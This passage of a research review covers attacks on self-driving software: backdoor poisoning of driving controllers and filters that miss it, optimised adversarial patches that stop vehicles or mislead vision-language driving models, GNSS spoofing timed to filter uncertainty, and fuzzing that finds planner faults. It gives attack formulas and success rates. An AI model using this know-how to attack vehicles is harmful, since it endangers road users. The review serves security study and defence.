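A developer can try to remove poisoned samples before training. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues tested two filters on their 80,000 genuine and 800 poisoned samples. The first, spectral signatures, flags samples whose internal representation in the network is a statistical outlier. It didn't separate the poisoned samples because they lay within the range of the genuine ones. The second, activation clustering, divides samples into two groups according to the activity of the network's second-to-last layer. The groups should be much more distinct in poisoned data than in clean data, but the separation score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data.

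The attackers had prepared for such filters. Before adding a poisoned sample, they calculated its distance from the centre of the genuine data, allowing for the normal relation between speed and spacing. The centre of the crash trigger was 8.8 units away, while 99% of genuine samples lay within about 27. Each poisoned sample paired an ordinary traffic situation with a wrong action. A filter that checked whether the action was safe might have worked better, since a careful driver would not accelerate towards a slower car 2.4 metres ahead.

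Filters that examine one sample at a time can also miss triggers spread over several time steps, because each step may look normal on its own. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes these from triggers that appear in a single moment. In *BadDreamer*, each frame looks natural, but the rider vanishes between the fourth and fifth. A filter that tracked objects across the whole clip might catch this, though Shuai and colleagues tested no defence.

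Trigger search examines the finished model. The defender calculates the smallest input change that reliably produces each possible output. An output that needs an unusually small change may be the target of a backdoor. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues point out that the leading methods were designed for images and don't transfer easily to sensor values such as speed. A controller's acceleration also varies continuously, so the defender has no short list of outputs to check. A search for image triggers would miss the Chinese question in the DriveVLM attack.

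Another option is to fine-tune the model on trusted data, often after removing neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues report that earlier work found this reduced accuracy on genuine images. They did not test trigger search or fine-tuning on their own controller. They did try a standard training penalty on large parameter values, in case the backdoor depended on overfitting, but the car still crashed.

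Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *Poster*, propose testing the model's predictions instead of the data or parameters. They consider a fleet that trains a world model together. A poisoned update could leave the model's predictions for the next moment accurate but corrupt those several steps ahead. Their server would run each updated model on hidden test scenes and reject updates that lead to unsafe predicted futures. Cars would also compare their predictions with what their sensors later recorded. In the *BadDreamer* case, this comparison might reveal that a rider who had vanished from the prediction was still on the road, even if nobody knew the trigger.

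Liu and Papadimitratos have so far published a design and a plan for simulator tests, but no results. The server in their design must inspect each vehicle's update, which conflicts with encryption methods that hide individual updates to protect privacy. They also leave open how to set the rejection threshold without excluding honest vehicles that have recorded rare hazards.

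## Whether a fooled model makes the vehicle drive wrongly in simulation

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still carry out an evasion attack on the finished model, for example by putting a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, where the car's camera will see it. Researchers usually test a patch on the model alone first, by counting the images in which the model makes the wrong prediction. They can then use a simulator to check whether these errors also change how the car drives. The errors do so less often than the tests on the model alone suggest.

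### Optimizing a patch over many views

A patch has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker optimizes it over many views at once. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, drove a simulated car through the chosen location several times and recorded its camera images. They then searched for the patch p that minimises

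w₁ Σₓ A(M(x + p)) + w₂ NPS(p) + w₃ TV(p) + w₄ SAL(p).

x is one of the recorded images, and x + p is the same image with the patch drawn at the size and angle it would have from the camera's position. The software blurs the patch and varies its colours slightly. M(x + p) is the driving model's output for the altered image, and A measures how far that output is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the car to stop and the model outputs a braking value b between 0 and 1, then A = 1 − b. If the model outputs waypoints, A is the sum of their squared distances from the car, so it is zero only if every waypoint is at the car's current position. For a steering attack, A combines the squared differences from a target speed and a target steering angle.

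The other terms depend only on the patch. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises fine detail that would blur at a distance. SAL penalises patterns that stand out. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. The attacker adjusts the patch in small steps along the gradient, as in an attack on a single image, but this gradient combines all the views. A patch that fools the model from only one position therefore scores badly.

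*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier attacks on stop signs sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, which doesn't match a real approach. A sign of width L at distance D has width s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at width s is proportional to 1/s². The car therefore records twice as many frames between 40 and 20 metres from the sign as between 20 and 10 metres, although the sign's width in the image doubles over each stretch. Uniform sampling gives too much weight to close-up views, when it may be too late to brake.

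### Why cars still stopped at hidden stop signs

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers. Only a quarter of the attacks and defences it counted had been tried in a test of the whole vehicle. For those involving camera-based object detection, the share was 7%.

The team then built a simulation platform called PASS and reproduced three published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector. They tested each attack in 45 combinations of five speeds from 16 to 48 km/h (10 to 30 mph), three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line illegally. The third hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but made the car cross illegally only at 16 km/h.

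The attacks failed mainly because of the tracker, which deletes an object only after the detector misses it in a set number of consecutive frames. Wang and colleagues list settings of six frames in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 40 in a research paper. If a patch hides the sign in 60% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, the chance is about one in a billion. Even a patch that works in 98% of frames would hide the sign in all 40 less than half the time. At 16 km/h, the car spent long enough near the sign for the tracker to delete it.

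Wang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2022 review, made the camera data more realistic. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then made the simulated car miss the sign as often as the detectors had. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran the sign at 40, 48 or 56 km/h. At 48 km/h, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

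The model-level success rates were also misleading. The highest, 71%, is an average over nine distance ranges. In five of these, all beyond 20 metres, the detector never found an unaltered sign either, so the average counts failures the attack didn't cause as successes.

### Patches designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, sampling sign sizes in proportion to 1/s² and using only distances at which a detection could still affect whether the car stopped in time. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign in ten simulated runs, for cases where it always stopped without an attack.

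| Detector | Speed | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% (after a further change) |
| YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

Averaged over all distances, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 55% to 74%, but in the range that matters for braking it rose from 31% to 69%. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly designed. A tracker protects the car against scattered errors, but much less against errors that an attacker concentrates where the car has to decide to brake.

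The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. At 56 km/h, it needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², but 36 metres at a gentler 3.4 m/s². With gentle braking, the original patch for YOLO v5 made the car run the sign in 20% of tests under one tracker setting and 50% under another, but it never did so with hard braking.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. Simulated runs with a published shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors ended in collisions 47% of the time even with the original pattern, and 82% of the time after the redesign. The comparison includes no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

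The simulator may also have underestimated the danger, because it dropped each detection independently at random. In real video, misses tend to come in runs, which cause a track to be deleted more often than the same number of scattered misses.

### Patches against three complete driving agents

Wong and colleagues attacked complete driving agents, which consist of a learned model and the controllers and written rules around it. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and chose the agents TCP, NEAT and Rails from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. All three rely on cameras. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, while Rails outputs driving commands directly. The team ran the submitted code unmodified, except when they switched off parts of it to find out why an attack had failed.

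Their attacker has the parameters of the camera model but no access to the rest of the agent. The attacker can print a patch and place it on a road, sign or building before the car arrives, but can't alter it afterwards or change the car's GPS readings. The team assumed that no human was supervising the car, so the patch didn't have to be inconspicuous.

Patches on a straight road stopped all three agents before they completed their routes. The result with TCP was the same in three repeats. Neither a patch of random noise nor one optimized without corrections for colour and lighting stopped the car.

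Steering attacks were much less successful. On the straight road, the patches shifted TCP's predicted path to the left, towards oncoming traffic. At a right-hand bend, they made TCP and NEAT predict a gentler turn. But the steering commands stayed close to normal, and neither car left its lane.

The main reason was a rule written into both agents. The car follows a route marked by GPS target points, and if the predicted waypoints point too far away from the next target, the agent ignores their direction and steers towards the target. To check this, the team replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn. Both cars stayed in their lanes with the rule on and left them with it off.

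With the rules off, the patch also made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still drove normally. Wong and colleagues think this was probably due to NEAT's PID controller, a standard formula that calculates steering from the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. But the same controller did carry out a constant false turn, so the patch may have altered the predicted path too weakly or too briefly to change the steering.

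The rule replaces only the steering direction, which probably explains why stopping attacks worked. If the model predicts waypoints at the car's current position, the rule does not make it move. An attacker who only wants to block traffic therefore has an easier task than one who wants to steer the car into another lane.

The team calculated from the competition routes that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town. Elsewhere, the controller or the limits of the patch could still prevent them. The team tested steering at only two locations and reported no steering attack on Rails, although Rails doesn't use GPS targets and might have been the easiest of the three to steer.

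This protection also depends on a trustworthy GPS position. The rule gives GPS priority over the camera model, which helps when the camera model is wrong. In a GNSS spoofing attack, it could steer a car out of a lane that the camera model had identified correctly. Wong and colleagues also note earlier research in which such rules caused driving errors without any attack.

### Pedestrians who walk beside the car

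A patch on a sign or road is visible only briefly as the car passes. *Dynamic Deception* kept a pattern in view for longer by printing it on pedestrians' shirts. The pattern looks like a red camellia but contains small changes that make a detector output "stop sign". The paper designed these changes using a different model from the one in the car.

Testing a stop-sign attack requires an agent that stops at stop signs and drives on when there isn't one. Of the 27 CARLA agents tested, only SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret camera images, did both. The competition's penalty for running a stop sign is low, so many agents may have learned to ignore the signs, and attacking those agents would show little.

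A single pedestrian never made the car stop, because a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. The team therefore split the image across two shirts and positioned the pedestrians so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. In some runs the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The table shows how often the car stopped completely for a supposed stop sign, and the ratio of stop signs to pedestrians that the agent reported.

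| Print on the two shirts | Stops, walking | Stops, standing | Stop-sign reports per pedestrian report, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.8 |
| Plain flower | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 25.6 |
| Flower with adversarial changes | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13.9 |

The evidence that the pedestrians' movement matters is fairly strong. The car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with two standing ones. These counts include tests in which the shirts carried only half an image. Movement kept the print in view, and the car slowed down before it reached the junction.

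The evidence that the adversarial changes had an effect is weak. The difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance, and the plain flower produced more stop-sign reports per pedestrian than the altered one. The team reasonably concludes that somebody could stop such a car by accident with an ordinary red flower print.

The setting may have helped too. The team had removed a real stop sign from the junction, and SimLingo reported about six stop signs per run there even with no pedestrians in sight. The team counted a stop as a success only if the agent's text output reported a stop sign at the time. That text may not reflect the computation that controlled the car.

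### Newer end-to-end models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language driving models in CARLA. They placed a patch on a bus-shelter advertisement to make the model advise accelerating towards a pedestrian, and another on a motorway billboard to make it advise turning right into a concrete barrier. The models gave dangerous advice in 74% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patch. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive samples, taken half a second apart, so averaging over a few frames wouldn't remove them.

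This success rate counts recommendations, not crashes. In a vehicle like Waymo's, which leaves urgent braking to a faster network, bad advice about a pedestrian might not affect braking. The attack also took about 6,000 queries per patch, so the attacker would need a copy of the model.

*Off the Rails* (2026) examines planners that generate several candidate paths and use a learned scorer to choose one. Its attack alters the camera images to make the scorer choose an unsafe path, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack succeeded every time on all four planners tested and reduced their driving scores by 40% to 80%. A rival attack with the same limit on image changes disturbed only path generation and reduced scores by 16% to 34%. The scorer could often still find a safe path among the disturbed ones.

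Even with this 100% success rate, only 26% to 51% of the chosen paths led to a collision. The test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes without closed-loop simulation, so it can't show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test on a simulated 1.1-kilometre route. The test attacked Transfuser and InterFuser, two CARLA agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. Only the camera images were corrupted, with blur, false objects or coloured stripes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. The table gives the scores for blur.

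| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Uncorrupted LiDAR data therefore didn't protect either agent. A model that learns to combine two sensors won't necessarily rely on the good one when the other fails. The smaller differences in score mean less, because a single offence can change the score a lot. Transfuser's score of 36, for example, corresponds to two collisions with vehicles.

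The other attacks gave irregular results. In one setting, false objects in every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 23.4, but false objects in every fourth frame reduced it to 1.1. The coloured stripes raised InterFuser's score from 74.2 to 100 in three of nine settings. InterFuser had timed out in the normal run because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily, so the stripes may have prevented some of those stops. The scores may also vary by chance, and one route isn't enough to tell.

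Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the agent's commands. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in other ways too. Running InterFuser with its safety controller switched off, as Wong and colleagues ran TCP with its rules switched off, would have tested the explanation directly.

### Drivers trained by reinforcement learning

In the mathematical model of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the adversary can falsify every observation a policy receives. In newer attacks on learned driving policies, the adversary chooses when to interfere, because most errors on an empty road have no effect.

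Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic and needs 5 seconds to make the turn. An oncoming car 40 metres away at 10 m/s will arrive in 4 seconds, so the policy should wait. If a false observation places that car 60 metres away, the policy calculates a gap of 6 seconds and starts the turn. The same 20-metre error ten seconds earlier might not have affected the car's driving.

*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) looks for such moments in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where a trained policy makes an unprotected left turn or joins a main road from a slip road. The attack disturbs the policy's actions when doing so is most likely to cause a collision. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too, so that it can plan several steps ahead. The attacker is rewarded specifically for dangerous events such as collisions, because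 if it were rewarded for any loss of driving performance, it might learn only to slow the car.

Both lines of work also use attacks to train the driver. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* trains the driver against its attacker and limits how far each round of training can change the driver's policy. It reports better resistance to learned, gradient-based and random errors in tests with three error sizes and two traffic densities. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the driver and the attacker on a left turn, so that the driver doesn't adapt to only one pattern of attack.

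SUMO simulates traffic movements and doesn't produce camera images, so these tests provide little evidence of how an outsider would create the false observations. They are more useful for finding the moments when a policy is fragile, because an ordinary sensor error at such a moment could cause the same collision.

Other road users can also create dangerous situations without falsifying any data. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed-loop platform that first lets an end-to-end model drive among vehicles replaying recorded movements. It then selects new paths for those vehicles by multiplying scores for how plausible a path is, how soon it leads to a collision and how smooth it is, so a path that causes a crash ranks low if no real driver would take it.

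### What simulators leave out

Simulators omit some difficulties for attackers and some for vehicles, so an attack may succeed more or less often on the road than in simulation. For example, CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches, so they switched off lighting effects on the patches. Before this correction, their patch failed in simulation. A printed patch can't avoid sunlight or shade, so small colour errors might defeat it too.

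For one stop-sign attack in *SoK*, Shen and colleagues compared detections in the simulator with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. The correlation is strong, but it covers only what the detector found, not whether a real car braked as the simulated one did. It therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Fernandez and colleagues, who argue that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems.

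The simulated attackers in *Dynamic Deception* are also unusually well coordinated, because software reads the car's exact speed and moves the pedestrians to match. Two people on a real pavement would have to judge the speed by eye and keep their shirts lined up for a camera whose position they might not know.

In Sahu and colleagues' tests, the simulator paused traffic until the agent responded. A real car keeps moving while its software computes, so an agent that recovers from an attack just in time in such a simulation could recover too late on a road.

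The routes can be too easy or too short. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the limits of Bench2Drive, a common closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The benchmark's 220 routes are about 150 metres long, each with one dangerous situation, in towns that the models may already have seen in training. The paper's own model, which it presents as the best on this benchmark, still succeeded on only 72% of the routes without any attack, so some failures in a test of an attack would have happened anyway.

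## Tests of positioning, motion prediction and planning software

A car that correctly detects every object around it can still drive off the road because its position estimate is wrong, brake because it wrongly predicts that another driver will change lanes, or stop for a box that isn't in its way. Researchers usually test positioning, prediction and planning software by replaying recorded drives with altered data, or by having a program search for scenes in which the software fails.

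### Why one false source should not be enough

A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public. In GNSS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts stronger imitations, and a receiver that locks onto them calculates a position the attacker has chosen. Jamming only drowns out the signals, which leaves the receiver without a position.

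A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres, so its software combines the satellite position with data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and a LiDAR locator. The IMU measures acceleration and rotation, from which the software calculates how the car has moved. The LiDAR locator matches the current laser scan to a stored high-definition map. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, examined 18 recent robotics papers on this kind of sensor fusion and found that 14 used a Kalman filter.

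In Baidu's Apollo software, the IMU updates the position estimate 200 times a second, the LiDAR locator corrects it five times a second, and the satellite receiver corrects it once a second. If a false satellite reading shifts the estimate to the left, five LiDAR readings pull it back before the next false satellite reading arrives. The filter also rejects any reading too far from its prediction.

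Shen and colleagues first tested this protection on artificial data without sensor noise. They tried false satellite readings with errors of up to 10 metres, in small steps, and no ten-second attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres. On a local road, the estimate has to be about 0.9 metres wrong before the car leaves the road, and 2.4 metres wrong before it enters the oncoming lane.

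### Attacking when the other sensors are uncertain

In a recording of a real drive, even the best attack still couldn't shift the estimated position by 0.9 metres in 76% of the ten-second periods, but in 14% it shifted it by more than 2 metres. In that 14%, the error grew exponentially until the filter rejected the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

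It happens because the filter's gain depends on its uncertainty. For a single coordinate, the gain is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the new reading. The usual chi-squared test rejects a reading that differs from the prediction by more than 1.96 × √(P + R).

Suppose the satellite readings have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the gain is 0.08 and the filter rejects any reading more than 20 centimetres from the prediction, so one false reading moves the estimate by less than 2 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation has grown to 20 centimetres, the gain is 0.8 and the limit is 44 centimetres, so a false reading 40 centimetres from the prediction moves the estimate by 32 centimetres.

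Accepting that reading also reduces the filter's calculated uncertainty to a standard deviation of 9 centimetres. If the LiDAR locator then gives the correct position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the filter accepts only readings within 26 centimetres of its estimate. The correct reading is 32 centimetres away, so the filter discards it.

The recorded data fit this explanation. Take-overs occurred mostly when the filter or the LiDAR locator reported high uncertainty, and raising either uncertainty value in the artificial data increased the error.

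An attacker outside the car can't read these values, so in FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker infers them from how the car moves. The attacker follows the car and adds a small constant sideways error to its satellite position. Most of the time, the LiDAR corrections cancel nearly all of it. When the filter is uncertain, the estimate shifts and the car steers visibly away from the centre of its lane. Once the attacker sees this, they start increasing the error exponentially.

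The team added false readings to six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a South Korean dataset. The table shows the share of starting times from which the attack succeeded, generally within two minutes.

| Test | Estimate wrong enough to leave the road | Estimate wrong enough to enter the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result of six | 97% | 91.3% |
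| Settings chosen on other recordings, average of five | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Apollo recording, both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Apollo recording, constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Apollo recording, growing error only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Apollo recording, random errors | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The first row overstates what an attacker could expect, because the team picked the best settings for each recording afterwards. The second row is more realistic, although the attacker would first need about an hour of trial attacks on the same model of car. The successes also aren't independent, since a single weak moment can make every attack that starts in the two minutes before it succeed. But the large difference between the full attack and its separate stages is good evidence that the timing matters.

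A car in a recording doesn't change course in response to a false position, so the team added the movements that Apollo's steering controller would have caused. The success rates on the Apollo recording fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. Obstacle detection didn't prevent these crashes because Apollo relied entirely on localization to detect that the car had strayed from its lane.

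Shen and colleagues did not spoof a real self-driving car, citing cost and legal restrictions. They also assumed that the attacker could track the victim's position to within centimetres while following it. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one they could obtain, so the results don't show whether other companies' cars have the same weakness.

### Replies to the attack

Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the position estimate with the lane markings that a camera detects. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) examines this defence. The comparison suits this attack because a car can't leave its lane without crossing a marking. However, the software has to allow for intended lane changes and worn paint, and an attacker can fool a lane detector.

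Other defences compare the satellite data with the car's own motion. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how far the car has moved according to the satellites and according to its onboard sensors, and train a network to follow the difference over time. On one dataset, their method detected both changes from normal to false signals within four sampling steps, but two changes are too few to estimate a detection rate. The comparison should be most sensitive while the error in the false position is growing, because a constant error doesn't change the distance the car appears to travel.

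*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a skilled attacker can keep the false track consistent with the car's motion and the road network. It proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data matches what the cameras and vehicle sensors record. The check could expose a false track that turns right while the car drives straight, but probably not a one-metre sideways shift on a straight road.

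Signing satellite signals would stop attackers from forging them directly, but Shen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would require major changes to satellites and receivers. Europe's Galileo system introduced signatures on its open service in July 2025. Receivers have to support these signatures, and an attacker may still be able to record and rebroadcast genuine signals.

Detecting the attack doesn't restore the correct position. A car that stops using its satellite receiver when its LiDAR position estimate is uncertain may be unable to find the hard shoulder, and could stop in a motorway lane instead.

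Surveys of attacks on machine learning can leave out this problem because most positioning software uses hand-written filters. The review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, covers only attacks that exploit deep-learning components. Future positioning software may use neural networks instead. *An End-to-End Learning-Based Multi-Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Localization* (2025), from the Chinese company DiDi, replaces the filter with a network that turns satellite, IMU and wheel-speed data directly into a position. Such a network has no explicit gain or outlier test for an engineer to inspect.

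### False maps and drones

The LiDAR locator can independently check the satellite readings only if its stored map is correct. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists poisoned maps, altered landmarks and corrupted motion measurements among the ways to make a machine drift or plan a route through an unsafe area. If someone shifted part of the map by a metre, the LiDAR locator could report a wrong position with high confidence, and the filter might then reject the correct satellite readings.

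Some cars build a map as they drive, using a learned model that draws lanes from sensor data. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, found that such models tend to predict symmetrical roads even where the road forks or merges. An attacker could exploit this bias with light or printed patterns at the roadside, leading the planner to choose an unsafe path. The thesis proposes fine-tuning the model on more asymmetrical roads. This would also help without an attacker, because the bias comes from the training data.

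The evidence on drones is weaker. Shen and colleagues also tested a fusion filter developed for drones, and FusionRipper succeeded every time. But random errors pushed this filter's estimate off the road in 95.9% of attempts, and even without an attack its error could exceed a metre. The team used a recording from a car, so the test provides little evidence about a drone in flight, which has no lane to leave and moves differently from a car.

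### A neighbouring car that misleads the forecast

Prediction software forecasts a nearby car's movements from its recent positions, so that car's driver can influence the forecast by how they drive. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on three learned models, using 100 scenes from each of three datasets of recorded traffic.

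The attack starts with a path that a car really drove and shifts its positions to make the forecast as wrong as possible. No position may move by more than 1 metre, so a car in the middle of its lane stays in that lane. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's averages. If a path breaks one of these limits, the software scales the shift down until the path complies.

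On average, the altered paths increased the mean forecast error by 167% and the error at the last predicted point by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast was wrong by more than 1.85 metres (half a lane width), which the team considers enough to change the self-driving car's decision. Even when the attack could move each position by at most 20 centimetres, the mean error on one dataset rose by 86%.

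These figures are for single forecasts, but a car makes a new forecast at every time step. On the same dataset, when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the share of errors above 1.85 metres fell from 53.6% to 22%. The attacker has less freedom in this case because one path has to produce all the false forecasts. Hijacking a car's route, as in *Beyond Crash*, requires misleading the car for much longer.

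The team examined how the attack affects planning in one case, where the attacker drives alongside the self-driving car. Shifting the attacker's path by at most half a metre increased the sideways forecast error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the attacker appeared to be changing lanes. Apollo's planning rules then called for braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake and could cause a rear-end collision. The team reproduced the attack with Apollo in a simulator. This case does not show how often false forecasts cause hard braking.

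A real car could drive the altered paths, but it would have to change acceleration more often than most drivers do. A simple detector based on this pattern caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. A careful human driver might also get ready to brake if a neighbouring car moved half a metre closer, so some of the autonomous car's reaction is reasonable caution.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to make the attacking paths more realistic. Forecast errors still rose by more than 50%, and the false forecasts made a simulated car leave the road or hit other vehicles. The Hong Kong thesis describes how ordinary objects can also mislead the forecast indirectly, when they are placed so that perception misjudges another road user's state.

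Defences can make ordinary forecasts worse. Zhang and colleagues trained models on randomly altered paths and smoothed the input, which reduced the error under attack by 26% but increased the error on ordinary data by 11%. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, got better results by combining training on attacks with additional varied data. Their model performed 46% better under attack and only 3% worse on ordinary data, and it reduced serious accidents when connected to a planner. Adding a map to one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested also reduced the error under attack by 31%, probably because the attacker's driving can't change the shape of the road.

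### Searching for objects that stop a planner

A planner can also fail when all its inputs are correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that make a self-driving car stop permanently or abandon a necessary manoeuvre. Their attacker can add only ordinary things, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, and none of these may block the self-driving car's path.

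Their program, PlanFuzz, finds such cases automatically, using rules the team calls planning invariants to distinguish needless stops from sensible ones. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if all stationary objects are outside the lane and no other road user is moving towards it. PlanFuzz generates random objects, moves any that break these conditions to the nearest permitted place and runs the planner.

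Most scenes don't stop the car, so recording only whether it stopped gives the search little guidance. PlanFuzz also measures how close the code came to a decision to stop, for example by how much the free width exceeded the minimum. It keeps the scenes that came closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process.

One fault it found was in Apollo 5.0's rule for roadside objects. The planner leaves a buffer of 0.4 metres beside every stationary object. If a box stands just outside each line of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates a free width of 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked.

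PlanFuzz found nine faults, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, another open-source driving stack. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. One could prevent it from changing lanes and reaching its destination, and the other caused an emergency stop.

| Cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| Buffer around roadside objects too wide | 2 |
| Buffer around vehicles in other lanes too wide | 1 |
| Overcautious rule about what a vehicle, pedestrian or parked bicycle will do | 5 |
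| Probable programming error | 1 |

One of the five overcautious rules applies at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Apollo waits for all vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, including bicycles up to 5 metres from a lane. In simulation, it waited indefinitely for bicycles parked beside the road.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a fault, while a general-purpose testing program found none in 24 hours. However, the comparison started from scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found faults, so it doesn't show how long a new search would take. PlanFuzz also can't prove that a planner has no other faults.

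The program gave the planners the true positions of all objects, so perception errors can't explain the stops. Wan and colleagues then ran three of the faults in a simulator with the complete driving stack, and the cars failed as predicted. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, with a cardboard box and a bin beside the lane. When they fed the recorded LiDAR data to Autoware, its output was a decision to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the fault, although the software never controlled the real car.

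### Caution makes a car easier to stop

A patch can fix the programming error, but the other eight faults come from rules meant to prevent collisions. In the example of the two boxes, Apollo's car would fit if the buffers were no more than 29.5 centimetres wide. But it would then pass closer to the boxes, with less room for errors in perception or positioning. A sideways position error of 30 centimetres, well below what FusionRipper can cause, would use up the whole margin.

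Wan and colleagues suggest changing the buffer with speed, because a slower car needs less clearance. A car that could pass the boxes at walking pace would lose some time but wouldn't block the road. They note that this rule is hard to design because the right clearance also depends on the vehicle and the road. The software could also look for suspicious arrangements of objects, but boxes beside a road are often just rubbish.

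The tests covered hand-written planners because, in 2022, Wan and colleagues regarded learned ones as experimental. A learned planner may have no fixed buffer to adjust, and it could learn the same excessive caution from its training data. The planning invariants would still apply, because they describe how the car should behave, not how its code works. The team suggests guiding the search with the model's gradient instead of the distance through the code.

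Learned planners still need written safety rules. Waymo, for example, checks its learned planner's proposals with a validation layer that includes such rules. If such a layer rejected every path within a fixed distance of an obstacle, two boxes could still stop the car, even if the learned planner had found a safe path between them.

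## Experiments on vehicles that share data

In collaborative perception, a car may act on another car's report of a pedestrian it can't see itself. A valid digital signature doesn't guarantee that the report is true. Researchers have tested what one dishonest car can make the others do, and whether comparing the cars' reports reveals which one is false.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

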